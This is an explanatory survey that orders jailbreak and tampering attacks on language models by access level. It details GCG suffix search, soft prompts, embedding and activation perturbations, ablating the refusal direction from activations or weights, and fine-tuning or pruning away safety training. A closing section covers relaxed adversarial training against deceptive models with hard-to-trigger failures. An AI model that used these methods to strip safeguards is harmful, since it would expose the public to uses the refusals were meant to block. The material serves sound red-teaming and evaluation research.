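# Attacks on language models ordered by access: from text prompts to weight fine-tuning

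## The five levels of attack and what a relaxation is

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Companies that turn such networks into assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with malware or weapons, and sometimes also try to remove the underlying knowledge. An attack on a language model is a deliberate attempt to get around that training. People with bad intentions attack models, and so do developers and outside testers who want to find the failures first.

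The most familiar attack is the jailbreak, a piece of text worded so that the model complies with a request it would otherwise refuse. Someone who has the model's files can also feed the network vectors that match no word, alter the numbers inside it while it runs, or retrain it. Testers are interested in these stronger attacks even for models that the public will only reach through a text box, because finding the worst possible text is a very hard search problem and an attacker with more freedom may face an easier one. Researchers disagree about how much they can learn about the hard search from the easier one.

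### From text to probabilities

When a user types "How do I pick a lock?", a program called the tokenizer splits the sentence into about seven tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. We write this sequence as t = (t₁, …, tₙ).

The network computes with vectors, so it first replaces each token with its embedding, a list of d numbers stored in a large table. The n embeddings form the rows of a matrix H⁰. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti et al., 2024) describes the rest of the computation as a stream of vectors that every layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, an attention block lets each position collect information from itself and the positions before it, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. The layer adds the output of both blocks to the stream. The vectors after layer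 l, written Hˡ, are the model's hidden activations.

After the last layer, L, the network multiplies the vector at the final position by another table, which yields one score for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities p for the next token. The system draws a token from p, adds it to the end of t and runs again. In short:

t → H⁰ → H¹ → … → Hᴸ → p

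Every arrow depends on the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. Call them θ.

Llama-3-8B, for example, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and a width d of 4,096, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* lists its vocabulary as 128,256 entries, which Meta's paper rounds to 128,000. For the seven-token question, H⁰ holds 28,672 numbers, each later layer produces another 28,672, and p holds 128,256 probabilities.

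### Where each attack makes its change

A hard prompt changes t and nothing else. The attacker chooses real tokens, and the model processes them as it would any other text.

A soft prompt bypasses the tokenizer and the embedding table. The attacker picks k vectors of width d, stacks them into a matrix S, and joins S to the embeddings of the ordinary tokens, so the network receives [S; H⁰]. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) defines the term this way. The technique comes from prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task with little compute by training a few input vectors while the weights stay fixed.

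An embedding perturbation shifts the embeddings of existing tokens from H⁰ to H⁰ + Δ, without adding positions. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, computed such an offset for many tokens at once and put no limit on its size. Without a limit, the attacker can choose any vector at that position, much as in a soft prompt. Other researchers cap the size of Δ. *Learning How to Ask* (2021), a study of prompt tuning, offers the intuition that small offsets should keep the network's activation patterns closer to those of its training.

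An activation attack makes the same kind of change deeper in the model, from Hˡ to Hˡ + Δˡ at one or more layers, and the layers above compute with the altered values. Some versions overwrite activations instead of shifting them. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) did this at every layer for a few added positions. Its aim was to adapt a model to a task by training few parameters, but an attacker would use the same operation.

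A weight attack changes the model's weights from θ to θ + Δθ. The attacker usually does this by fine-tuning, which means continuing the model's training on examples they choose, though deleting some of the weights also counts. The change applies to every later input.

The table lists the number of free choices at each level for Llama-3-8B. The last column converts these numbers to a common measure, the memory needed to store one attack at 16 bits per value.

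| Attack | What changes | Free choices | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt, 20 tokens | t | about 10¹⁰² strings | 42 bytes |
| Soft prompt, 20 vectors | S joined to H⁰ | 81,920 real numbers | 164 kB |
| Embedding perturbation, 20 tokens | H⁰ + Δ | 81,920 real numbers | 164 kB |
| Activation attack, 20 positions, 32 layers | Hˡ + Δˡ | about 2.6 million real numbers | 5.2 MB |
| Weight attack | θ + Δθ | 8 billion real numbers | 16 GB |

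The first figure is 128,256 to the 20th power. The second is 20 × 4,096, and multiplying that by 32 gives the figure for activations. *Learning How to Ask* also counts the embedding layer, which would bring the activation total to 2.7 million. These numbers measure how much an attacker can specify, not how much damage the attacker can do. An activation attack on a single layer has 81,920 free choices, the same number as the soft prompt, but it acts later in the computation.

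Authors use the names loosely. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, list an attack that Schwinn's group published in 2024 as an embedding perturbation and count it as tampering with the model. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) labels the same attack a soft prompt and groups it under prompt-level attacks, with methods that produce ordinary text. A reader who compared "prompt-level" success rates across the two papers would be comparing different things. Che and colleagues also use "prompt" loosely, calling a size-limited offset on the embeddings of an existing sentence an "embedding space prompt" and the same kind of offset at layer 5 a "latent pseudoprompt".

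From here on, "soft prompt" means vectors that take up their own positions in the input sequence, and "embedding perturbation" means an offset added to the embeddings of tokens already there. "Embedding attack" could mean either, so it is best avoided. "Tampering attack", as in Che and colleagues, covers changes to embeddings, activations and weights. It also includes soft prompts, so it applies to every level above the hard prompt.

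### Why a larger space can be easier to search

An attacker with 81,920 numbers to set has an easier job than one with 20 tokens to pick, because the first can use gradients directly. An attacker typically fixes a target, such as a reply that opens by agreeing to help, and a loss that measures how improbable that target is under the model. Every operation from H⁰ to p is smooth, so one backward pass through the network gives the slope of the loss with respect to all 81,920 numbers. The attacker can then move them all slightly downhill in a single step.

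The step from text to H⁰ has no slope, because no token lies a thousandth of the way from "lock" to "door". *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) gives this as the reason gradient methods cannot work directly on text. An attacker limited to tokens can still compute the slope at the current embeddings and use it as a hint about which token to try next. It is only a hint because the slope describes very small changes, and swapping a token is a large one. A 20-token string has about 2.6 million variants that differ by one token (20 positions times 128,255 alternatives), and scoring each one exactly takes a run of the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) judged gradient attacks on text still unreliable, partly for this reason and partly because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour a lot. It generally recommends methods that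 search over text directly.

Early results fit this account. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) remarks, on anecdotal evidence, that soft-prompt attacks are relatively trivial to construct. Schwinn and colleagues needed an average of 8.8 forward and backward passes to make Llama-2-7b-chat, an older Meta model, begin an affirmative reply to every request in a harmful set. They report that this was several orders of magnitude faster than the text attacks of the time. An affirmative opening is a weak test of success, though, since some of the attacked models then repeated a phrase over and over.

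Attacking an inner layer can help further. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that such an attack takes less compute, because the gradient passes back through fewer layers. They also expect some failures to be easier to find there, since inner layers represent concepts more abstractly than the input does.

The attacker gives up a result that anyone could type. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* notes that optimised soft prompts usually correspond to no tokens, and public interfaces do not normally accept vectors. Converting the vectors back into tokens is a research problem in itself. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation* (2024) reports that an earlier attack on embeddings produced no usable text suffix, and adds regularisation to the search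 to obtain tokens.

### Relaxations and bounds

Mathematicians call this a relaxation. They replace a hard search problem with a similar one that allows more options. In integer programming, for example, the answer must consist of whole numbers. Dropping that requirement gives a linear program, which is far easier to solve and whose best value is at least as good as that of the best whole-number answer.

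For attacks, let B(a) stand for how badly the model behaves under attack a, say the number of harmful requests out of 100 that it answers. Let P be the set of all hard prompts of some length. A tester would like to know the maximum of B over P, the worst behaviour that text can cause. Searching finds some prompt a, and all that follows is

B(a) ≤ maximum of B over P.

The search has produced a lower bound. If it finds nothing, the bound is uninformative, and a better search may still find a prompt that works. Che and colleagues start their case against relying on prompts alone with this point, and note that there are vastly more 20-token strings than particles in the known universe.

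Now take a larger set R, for example all soft prompts of the same length. If R contains everything in P, and B gives shared members the same score, then

maximum of B over P ≤ maximum of B over R.

A tester who knew the right-hand side would have an upper bound. If even the worst soft prompt got no harmful answers, no text of the same length could get any.

That conclusion depends on two conditions. The first is containment, which can fail. For instance, a tight cap on an embedding perturbation may leave the embeddings of other real tokens out of range. The second is that the tester must solve the relaxed problem exactly or otherwise prove that no member of R exceeds a certain score. Gradient descent does neither, because it follows the slope from its starting point and can stop at a point that is better only than those nearby. Li and Liang argued that free input embeddings place an upper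 bound on what discrete prompts can achieve. That holds for the best possible embeddings, but an experiment yields only the ones that training finds. When Li and Liang optimised activations directly, training was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate and the starting point.

Suppose the worst 20-token prompt would get 60 harmful answers out of 100, but the tester's search finds one that gets 35. The worst soft prompt would get 95, but gradient descent stops at one that gets 50. The tester knows that text can get at least 35. They would be wrong to conclude that it can get at most 50, even though R contains P, because the worst text prompt would get 60.

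To get a true upper bound on an image classifier's error, researchers construct a convex region that contains every activation a small change to the image could produce. A linear program can then use this region to compute a guaranteed limit on the error. This limit can still be loose, meaning far above the error that any real image would cause. At the level of weights, even the exact maximum gives no information about the model being tested, because an attacker who can set all 8 billion weights can always install a different model that gets the worst possible score. The result is informative only if the size or duration of the change is limited.

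Testers can therefore make two kinds of error. A false negative is a failure that exists at some level but that the attack used there did not find. In the example, both the soft-prompt search and the text search have false negatives. A false positive is a failure that a tampering attack finds but that no hard prompt can cause. This may happen because the attack pushed the network into an unreachable internal state, meaning one that no hard prompt produces. However, an unreachable state does not prove that the failure is a false positive, since some hard prompt might cause the same output through different states.

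False negatives are also easier to confirm than false positives. A tester can confirm a false negative with one successful stronger attack, but confirming a false positive requires showing that all of roughly 10¹⁰² strings fail, which is the search the relaxation was supposed to avoid.

### What an attacker can read and what an attacker can change

The five levels sort attacks by what the attacker changes. Much writing on access sorts them by what the attacker can see, or mixes the two. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which allows queries and shows outputs; grey-box access, which adds some internal information, such as activations or token probabilities; and white-box access, which gives full access, including the ability to fine-tune. This scale suits auditors, because whoever holds the files can both read and alter them, but an attacker may be able to do only one of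 these.

The hard-prompt attacks that Che and colleagues ran include a sentence they wrote by hand, an attack guided by the model's token probabilities, and two that used gradients, which require the weights. All of them produce text that anyone could paste into a chat window. The attacker does not need to see inside the target model. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, were prompts that researchers had computed on open models.

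Conversely, an attacker can carry out a weight attack without seeing the model's weights. For example, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an online service while the weights stayed on its servers.

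## How an attack is carried out at each level

Most attacks minimise the same loss, whatever their level, but the attacker searches for the minimum in different ways.

### The shared objective

Suppose a model refuses to answer "How do I pick a lock?" The attacker first writes down how a compliant reply would begin, for example "Sure, here is how to pick a lock". Call the request x and the tokens of this target y₁, …, yₘ. The model gives each target token a probability, based on the request and the target tokens before it. The attacker minimises the cross-entropy of the target:

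ℒ = −Σⱼ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) informally describes this loss as the model's surprise at the target. If a target had three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the model would produce the whole target one time in a hundred, and the loss would be −log 0.01, or about 4.6. At a loss of 0.1, the model would produce the target about nine times in ten.

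*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* gives two reasons for targeting only the opening of a reply. A full answer would commit the attacker to one of many possible wordings, and it would suit only one request. The attacker instead relies on the model's tendency to keep complying once it has started. A single word such as "Sure" would be too short a target, because a prompt telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make that word likely. The target therefore repeats the request.

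Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) object in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* that a model's reply to a successful attack often differs from the target, so the loss can be an unreliable measure of which attacks work. Their method, described below, uses no target.

An attacker can minimise the loss for one request or look for a single change that lowers the total loss over many requests, which is called a universal attack. Che and colleagues used only universal attacks. Some of the models they attacked had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, and they tested these models with multiple-choice questions in biology. A single change that helps on many questions is more likely to have brought out knowledge than an attack fitted to one question, which could simply force the model to output the right letter.

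### Hard prompts

The standard gradient method for text is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It appends a suffix (20 tokens in that paper) to the request and changes the suffix one token at a time.

To get a slope for tokens, GCG writes each one as a one-hot vector. This is a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's own entry and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the embedding table picks out the token's embedding. The loss is therefore a smooth function of the entries in the list, even though only lists with a single 1 correspond to text. Each round then has four steps:

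1. Run the model forwards and backwards once. This gives the slope of the loss for every vocabulary entry at every suffix position.
2. At each position, keep the 256 tokens with the most negative slopes. With 20 positions, this leaves 5,120 possible swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these swaps at random, apply each one separately to the current suffix, and run the model on the results to get their true losses.
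4. Keep the version with the lowest loss and start again.

In the paper, the attack ran for 500 rounds, for a total of 256,000 evaluations of candidate suffixes. For Llama-3-8B, the second step would discard 99.8% of the roughly 2.6 million possible single-token swaps before the attacker tried any.

AutoPrompt, an earlier method, works almost identically to GCG but picks one position in advance each round and considers swaps only there. Because of this restriction, AutoPrompt made Llama-2-7B-Chat output the exact target for only 3% of harmful strings, compared with 57% for GCG using the same number of candidates per round.

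The weak point of GCG is the slope. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the embedding at one position. GCG estimates the effect of replacing token u with token v as

change in ℒ ≈ (embedding of v − embedding of u) · g

*GlitchMiner* (2024) attributes this estimate's errors to the distance between token embeddings. *TAO-Attack* (2026) adds that the formula does not separate the direction of a move from its length. Suppose one candidate lies one unit away, directly downhill, and another lies three units away at an angle of 60 degrees to the downhill direction. Per unit of slope, the estimate predicts an improvement of 1 for the first and 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 for the second. GCG ranks the second higher, though most of that move goes sideways and it is long enough for the slope to change along the way.

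*ADAPT* (2026), which optimises prompts to activate chosen features inside a model, tested how well GCG's gradient ranking predicts which token swaps lower the loss. Among the 1,024 tokens that GCG ranked best, the swaps that lowered the loss were spread almost evenly over the ranks. When the researchers drew candidates without using the gradient, the top-ranked tokens supplied more than their share of improvements, but rank made little difference in the middle of the range. The gradient seems to help GCG narrow down the vocabulary, but it is a poor guide for choosing among the tokens that remain.

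GCG can work with a rough gradient because it uses the gradient only to select candidate token swaps, then chooses among them by their true loss. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaces the computed gradient with a prediction that takes less compute.

The search still misses many suffixes that would work. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, GCG found a working suffix for 56% of harmful requests when it optimised a separate suffix for each one. A single suffix optimised over 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new requests. That suffix was the same length as the others, 20 tokens, so the individual searches could have found it. Many of the searches that failed therefore probably missed a suffix that worked.

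These percentages describe models from 2023. Success rates in papers from 2023 and 2024 generally come from models that developers have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to how current models would fare. The methods are still in use, as the papers from 2026 show.

For the universal suffix, GCG sums the gradients from the different requests, after scaling down large gradients so that no single request dominates. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than starting with all of them. The attacker can also sum the losses of several models, because they can all take the same text as input. This is harder with embedding vectors, since each model has its own embedding table.

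Some text attacks use no gradients. BEAST uses the model's own token probabilities to build a suffix token by token, keeping several promising versions at each step. PAIR uses a second language model to write a prompt and then revise it based on how well it worked. Che and colleagues adapted both to produce one suffix for many questions.

### Soft prompts

The attacker can train free vectors by prompt tuning, instead of choosing candidates and testing them. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) applied this method to ordinary tasks such as reading comprehension. They placed vectors in front of the embedded input of Google's T5 models and trained these vectors to make the correct answers more probable. Five vectors for the largest model, which has 11 billion parameters, contain 20,480 numbers.

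Lester and colleagues found that the details of the set-up mattered less as the models grew. In smaller models, vectors that started from random values did worse than those that started from the embeddings of real words. In the largest model this difference disappeared, and even a single vector worked well. For models of all sizes, using more than 20 vectors brought only small gains.

An attacker does the same thing but replaces the correct answers with the affirmative target. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, placed the vectors S after the request and updated them by the rule

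S ← S − η · sign(∇ℒ)

Here ∇ℒ is the slope of the loss with respect to every number in S, and η is a small step size. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so a steep slope does not cause a large jump. If three of the slopes are 0.002, −3 and 0.5 and η is 0.001, the three numbers change by −0.001, +0.001 and −0.001. Schwinn and colleagues also tried ordinary gradient descent and three other variants, and found the signed version the most stable.

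As in their 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues set no limit on how far the attack could move the vectors, because they were looking for the model's worst behaviour. They did not change the embeddings of the request itself, since that risked overfitting the attack and degrading the text that followed.

For an individual attack, they optimised S for one request. For a universal attack, they averaged the loss over all requests in a training set and then tested the result on other requests. The universal attacks from the last step worked less well than those from earlier steps. Similarly, GCG suffixes from late in a run transferred less well to other models, so a lower loss on the target does not guarantee a better attack.

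### Offsets to embeddings and activations

An embedding perturbation or an activation attack uses the same gradients but usually limits the size of the change. The usual method is projected gradient descent, in which the attacker repeats two operations on the offset Δ:

1. Take a step downhill: Δ ← Δ − η∇ℒ.
2. If the length ‖Δ‖ now exceeds a chosen limit ε, shrink the offset to that length: Δ ← εΔ/‖Δ‖.

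The length of the offset is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the maximum length ε is 2 and a step produces an offset of length 2.5, the attacker multiplies every entry by 0.8. This reduces the length to 2 without changing the offset's direction.

The limit keeps the attack tied to what the model computed from the text. Without it, an offset at the last layer could force almost any next token, regardless of what the earlier layers computed. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* adds a second restriction to keep the attack from pushing the model into an irrelevant region. After each attack, it clips the altered activations to the range between the lowest and highest unaltered values across all neurons in the current batch of examples. This safeguard is loose, because each activation can be within the range while together they form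 a combination that no text produces.

Choosing ε, the limit on the size of a perturbation, is largely trial and error. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports that perturbation size is hard to interpret and hard to choose on principle. This is partly because neurons have different typical ranges, so the same offset may be trivial for one and extreme for another. The researchers tried a distance measure that corrects for this but saw no clear difference in results. In every experiment, they tried a range of limits and picked one.

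Both papers developed their attacks to train models to resist them, but the attacks had different goals. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* used an untargeted attack, which raises the loss on a good reply and so pushes the model away from it in any direction. Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted attack, which lowers the loss on a specific harmful reply, as GCG does. They altered only the prompt positions.

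The attacker also has to choose a layer. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* settled on layer 4. Altering the main stream of vectors there worked better than altering the queries, keys and values that the attention blocks compute from it. Sheshadri and colleagues generally got better results from attacking several layers at once, and used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, each with its own limit. Both groups judged a layer by how much the training improved the model, so their choices may not be the best layers to attack for breaking it.

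Che and colleagues perturbed the sentence that introduced the multiple-choice biology questions, both at the embeddings and at layer 5. Every test question came after this sentence, so they could use one offset for all of them.

### Steering and removing a direction

The attacks so far search for an offset by repeatedly measuring the loss. An attacker can also compute a direction once, by comparing activations, and apply it without a target reply.

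Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They averaged each group's activations at every layer and at every token position between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply, where the model has read the whole request. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave a candidate vector for each combination of layer and position. Using 32 more instructions of each kind, they chose the vector r that best controlled refusal without otherwise changing the model's behaviour much.

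They then used r in two ways. Adding it to the activations at the layer it came from,

h → h + r

made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga. This is steering: the attacker adds the same vector whatever the input. To stop refusals, they instead removed the direction from every activation at every layer and position:

h → h − (r̂ · h) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The term in brackets measures how far h points along r̂, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. For example, if h is (2, 1) and r̂ is (0.6, 0.8), the bracket equals 2, and the result is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. The amount removed depends on the input, so removal is not a fixed offset, although the direction is fixed. Arditi and colleagues found that it reduced refusals in all 13 chat models they studied, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

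*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies both operations to two more recent open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. It computes the direction from prompts that models refused and prompts that they did not, instead of from harmful and harmless prompts.

Later work found that refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed different directions for 11 categories of refusal. Safety refusals, for instance, were closer to one another than to refusals caused by an unclear request. Steering along any of these directions had much the same effect, but removing directions showed that refusal had several components. *Minionese* (2026) summarises two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately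 from refusal. After a successful jailbreak, a model may therefore still represent the request as harmful. Removing one direction may leave some refusals in place, so a tester who sees refusals persist cannot conclude that the model is robust to activation attacks in general.

Xu and colleagues compute the size of the change as well as its direction. At each layer, they train a simple classifier to tell the activations of malicious instructions from those of safe ones. The classifier computes a score w · h + b, where w and b are learned, and converts it into a probability that the instruction is malicious. The attack then makes the smallest change to h that brings this probability down to 0.01%. The shortest route is straight across the classifier's boundary, along w, and the signed distance to travel is

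(−9.2 − (w · h + b)) / ‖w‖

where −9.2 is the score that corresponds to 0.01%. If the score is 4, which means a probability of 98%, and w has length 2, the attacker moves h by 6.6 units against w. An activation already below the threshold stays as it is.

Xu and colleagues also use the classifier to choose which layers to attack, skipping any where it is less than 90% accurate on new examples. In Llama-2 and Vicuna, another early chat model, accuracy passed 95% only from about the tenth layer. An optimised offset can work at earlier layers, such as layer 4 or 5, because the gradient shows how a change there will affect the output even if the layer does not yet separate harmful requests from safe ones.

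Xu and colleagues criticise other steering methods for using the overall difference between two groups of activations as the steering direction. If the groups are spread out unevenly, that direction may cross the boundary between them at a slant. The attacker then has to push the activations further, which may make the text repetitive or irrelevant. Their evidence covers two methods, but not the one used by Arditi and colleagues.

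### Changing the weights

An attacker can also remove the refusal direction by editing the weights. Arditi and colleagues replaced every matrix W that writes into the stream of activations with W − r̂(r̂ᵀW), where r̂ is the refusal direction and r̂ᵀ is the same vector written as a row. The edited matrices can't write anything along r̂, so the model behaves exactly like the original with the direction removed while it runs. The attacker needs only the direction, not gradients or examples of harmful replies. The same attack can therefore count as an activation attack or a weight attack, depending on how the attacker implements it.

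Fine-tuning returns to the shared objective. The attacker collects requests and the replies they want, and lowers the cross-entropy of those replies by changing the weights:

θ ← θ − η∇ℒ

In full fine-tuning, the attacker updates all the weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, makes this cheaper. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, left each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trained two thin matrices whose product they added to it:

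W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, is small and is unrelated to the refusal vector. For any input, BA changes the output by a combination of the r columns of B. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and training starts from the unaltered model. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, which makes it easier to keep other settings the same when the rank changes.

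A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 as an example, at which LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers for that matrix, or 0.4% of the total. Che and colleagues used rank 16, which doubles this to 131,072. After training, the attacker can add BA to W₀ once and save a model with the same size and speed as the original.

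The refusal edit is a rank-1 LoRA update to each matrix it changes. Setting B to −r̂ and A to r̂ᵀW₀ gives exactly the formula of Arditi and colleagues. Even rank-1 updates can therefore express a powerful attack, although fine-tuning may not find this particular one.

Some weight attacks don't aim at a harmful reply. Pruning, for example, deletes weights to make a model smaller. Che and colleagues used Wanda, a pruning method designed for compression and introduced in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its absolute value by the overall size of the input it acts on, measured on a sample of ordinary text, and deletes the lowest-scoring weights first. A weight of 0.1 on an input of size 50 scores 5, and a weight of 1 on an input of size 2 scores 2, so Wanda deletes the larger weight first.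 It compares weights only within the same row of a matrix and does not adjust those that remain.

Che and colleagues deleted 15% of the weights, which is a mild change. When Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights in the layers of Llama-2-7B, its average accuracy on seven standard tasks fell only from 59.7% to 56.2%.

Fine-tuning on harmless text is also undirected. Che and colleagues used LoRA to train models on 400 passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The training objective is to predict encyclopedia text, so any return of suppressed behaviour is a side effect. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that training on common, benign datasets weakened safety training, though less than training on harmful examples did. Neither pruning nor benign fine-tuning searches for the worst case, so a model that withstands both may still fail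 under a weight attack aimed at harmful behaviour.

### What the attacks cost

Che and colleagues counted the forward and backward passes each attack used. All their models were versions of Llama-3-8B, so the passes are roughly comparable.

| Attack | Level | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Hard prompt | 5,120–25,600 | 10–50 |
| AutoPrompt | Hard prompt | 2,560–12,800 | 10–50 |
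| PAIR | Hard prompt | 1,920 | 0 |
| BEAST | Hard prompt | 630 | 0 |
| Handwritten prompt | Hard prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Embedding perturbation | Embeddings | 600 | 600 |
| Activation attack, layer 5 | Activations | 600 | 600 |
| Wanda pruning | Weights | 224 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, full or LoRA | Weights | 1–16 | 1–16 |

On these figures, GCG took hundreds or thousands of times more forward passes than fine-tuning. Che and colleagues warn that the counts do not translate directly into computing operations, because the attacks processed texts of different lengths. Their fine-tuning figures are also inconsistent, because they report 1 to 16 steps in the count but list runs of 25 and 50 steps in the settings for the unlearned models.

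The way passes are counted also seems to favour fine-tuning. The figures for GCG match 10 to 50 rounds of 512 candidates, with each candidate counted as one pass. Each fine-tuning step also appears to count as one pass, although it processes a batch of 8 to 64 examples. If we count each example separately, the listed runs on unlearned models take 64 to 400 forward passes and as many backward passes, each of which takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. Fine-tuning then still takes much less computation than GCG, but its advantage over the embedding and activation attacks shrinks or disappears.

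The GCG runs in the comparison by Che and colleagues were also short, at ten rounds, which can replace at most ten tokens. The original GCG paper used 500 rounds. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which uses GCG to reconstruct a model's input from its output, used 700 rounds with 700 candidates each, or about 490,700 forward passes. A longer run might have succeeded where the short ones failed, so their failures are weaker evidence of robustness than failures of a full-length search.

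Weight attacks also need a lot of memory, which a count of passes doesn't measure. According to Hu and colleagues, fully fine-tuning GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, took 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory. LoRA reduced this to 350 gigabytes because the training software no longer had to keep running statistics for every weight. A soft prompt or an activation offset needs at most a few megabytes beyond the memory for the model itself and the backward pass. PAIR and handwritten prompts don't require access to the model's files, so the company that runs the model can supply the hardware.

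## Three views on how much access a test should grant

A tester who has a model's files can run any of these attacks, including ones that the model's users could never carry out. Some researchers want testers to use that extra access to attack the model harder than any real attacker will. Others think a test should allow only what the expected attacker can do, because a failure that no user can cause may not matter. A third group thinks fine-tuning can change a model's behavior in more ways than any other attack, but that testers still have to run the simpler ones.

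### Testing with more access than the attacker has

The case for extra access goes back at least to 2018, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how to ensure that an AI system never fails catastrophically, even on rare inputs. An obvious approach is to train an adversary to look for inputs that make the system fail, then train the system on the ones it finds. Christiano expected the adversary to miss some. In his illustration, the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find, so the 10th takes 17 minutes, the 20th 12 days and the 30th 34 years.

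Christiano treated formal verification, which aims to prove that no bad input exists, as the counterpart to the adversary's search for one. The most direct proof checks every possible input, which is as unmanageable as the adversary's search. A proof system shortens the proof by covering many cases at once, including some that no real input produces. For the adversary, this means a larger set of allowed attacks. If researchers choose that set well, the proof gets shorter and the adversary's search gets easier.

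Christiano suggested, among other options, letting the adversary control part of the model's internal computation. The adversary should have enough control to produce any failure that could arise naturally, but not so much that it could make any model fail. Researchers could define failure over the larger set of cases this control makes possible, then train an adversary to search that set for failures. If it found none, they could accept that as statistical evidence without requiring a formal proof.

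Evan Hubinger developed Christiano's proposals in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). The aim is to rule out "unacceptable" behaviour, such as deception. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting both count as acceptable, so that the requirement does not make the model's task much harder.

In this scheme the adversary doesn't have to produce an input. It only has to describe one, and Hubinger calls the description a pseudo-input. For example, nobody can write a message that contains next year's election results, but anyone can describe it. Christiano set two conditions on the descriptions that the adversary may use:

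- It must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on all of them.
- If the model behaves unacceptably on any of them, the adversary must be able to find one easily.

A larger set of descriptions helps the adversary but makes it harder for a good model to pass. "An input that contains X" is a fair description, but "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" is unfair because no model could behave well on such inputs. In terms of relaxations, the first condition guards against false positives and the second against false negatives.

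Hubinger thought that a strict rule about which descriptions to allow might be unnatural, and weighted them by probability instead. The adversary looks for the description α that maximises

P(input fits α) × P(model misbehaves, given that the input fits α)

where both probabilities refer to the model's use after release. Suppose one input in 10,000 will contain those election results, and the model misbehaves on half of them. The product is then one in 20,000. The description about killing everyone scores 100% on the second factor, but if such inputs hardly ever occur, the first factor makes the product tiny. An adversary can therefore describe strange situations freely, and they count only as far as they are likely to happen.

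### A failure that no tester can trigger

Christiano's example of a failure that ordinary testing can't find is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. This 617-digit number from a public factoring contest is the product of two large primes, which nobody had published when Hubinger wrote. The model can recognize the factors by multiplying them and comparing the result with RSA-2048, but a tester has to search for them. The search is easy for a small number such as 8,633, whose factors are 89 and 97, but hopeless for 617 digits, so adversarial training will almost certainly never trigger the failure. Somebody may still publish the factors after the model's release, and an input containing them could then trigger it.

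Hubinger extended the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. Some of these are worse for a tester than RSA-2048, which is known to have factors, because a model's trigger could be something that may not exist.

The adversary can describe a dangerous input in one short sentence, but the judge must then predict what the model would do with an input that nobody can supply. Hubinger acknowledges that this moves the difficulty from the adversary to the judge. In the extreme case, the adversary submits "an input on which the model misbehaves" and leaves all the work to the judge. Hubinger therefore concludes that the approach depends on transparency tools that let the judge understand the model's internal computation.

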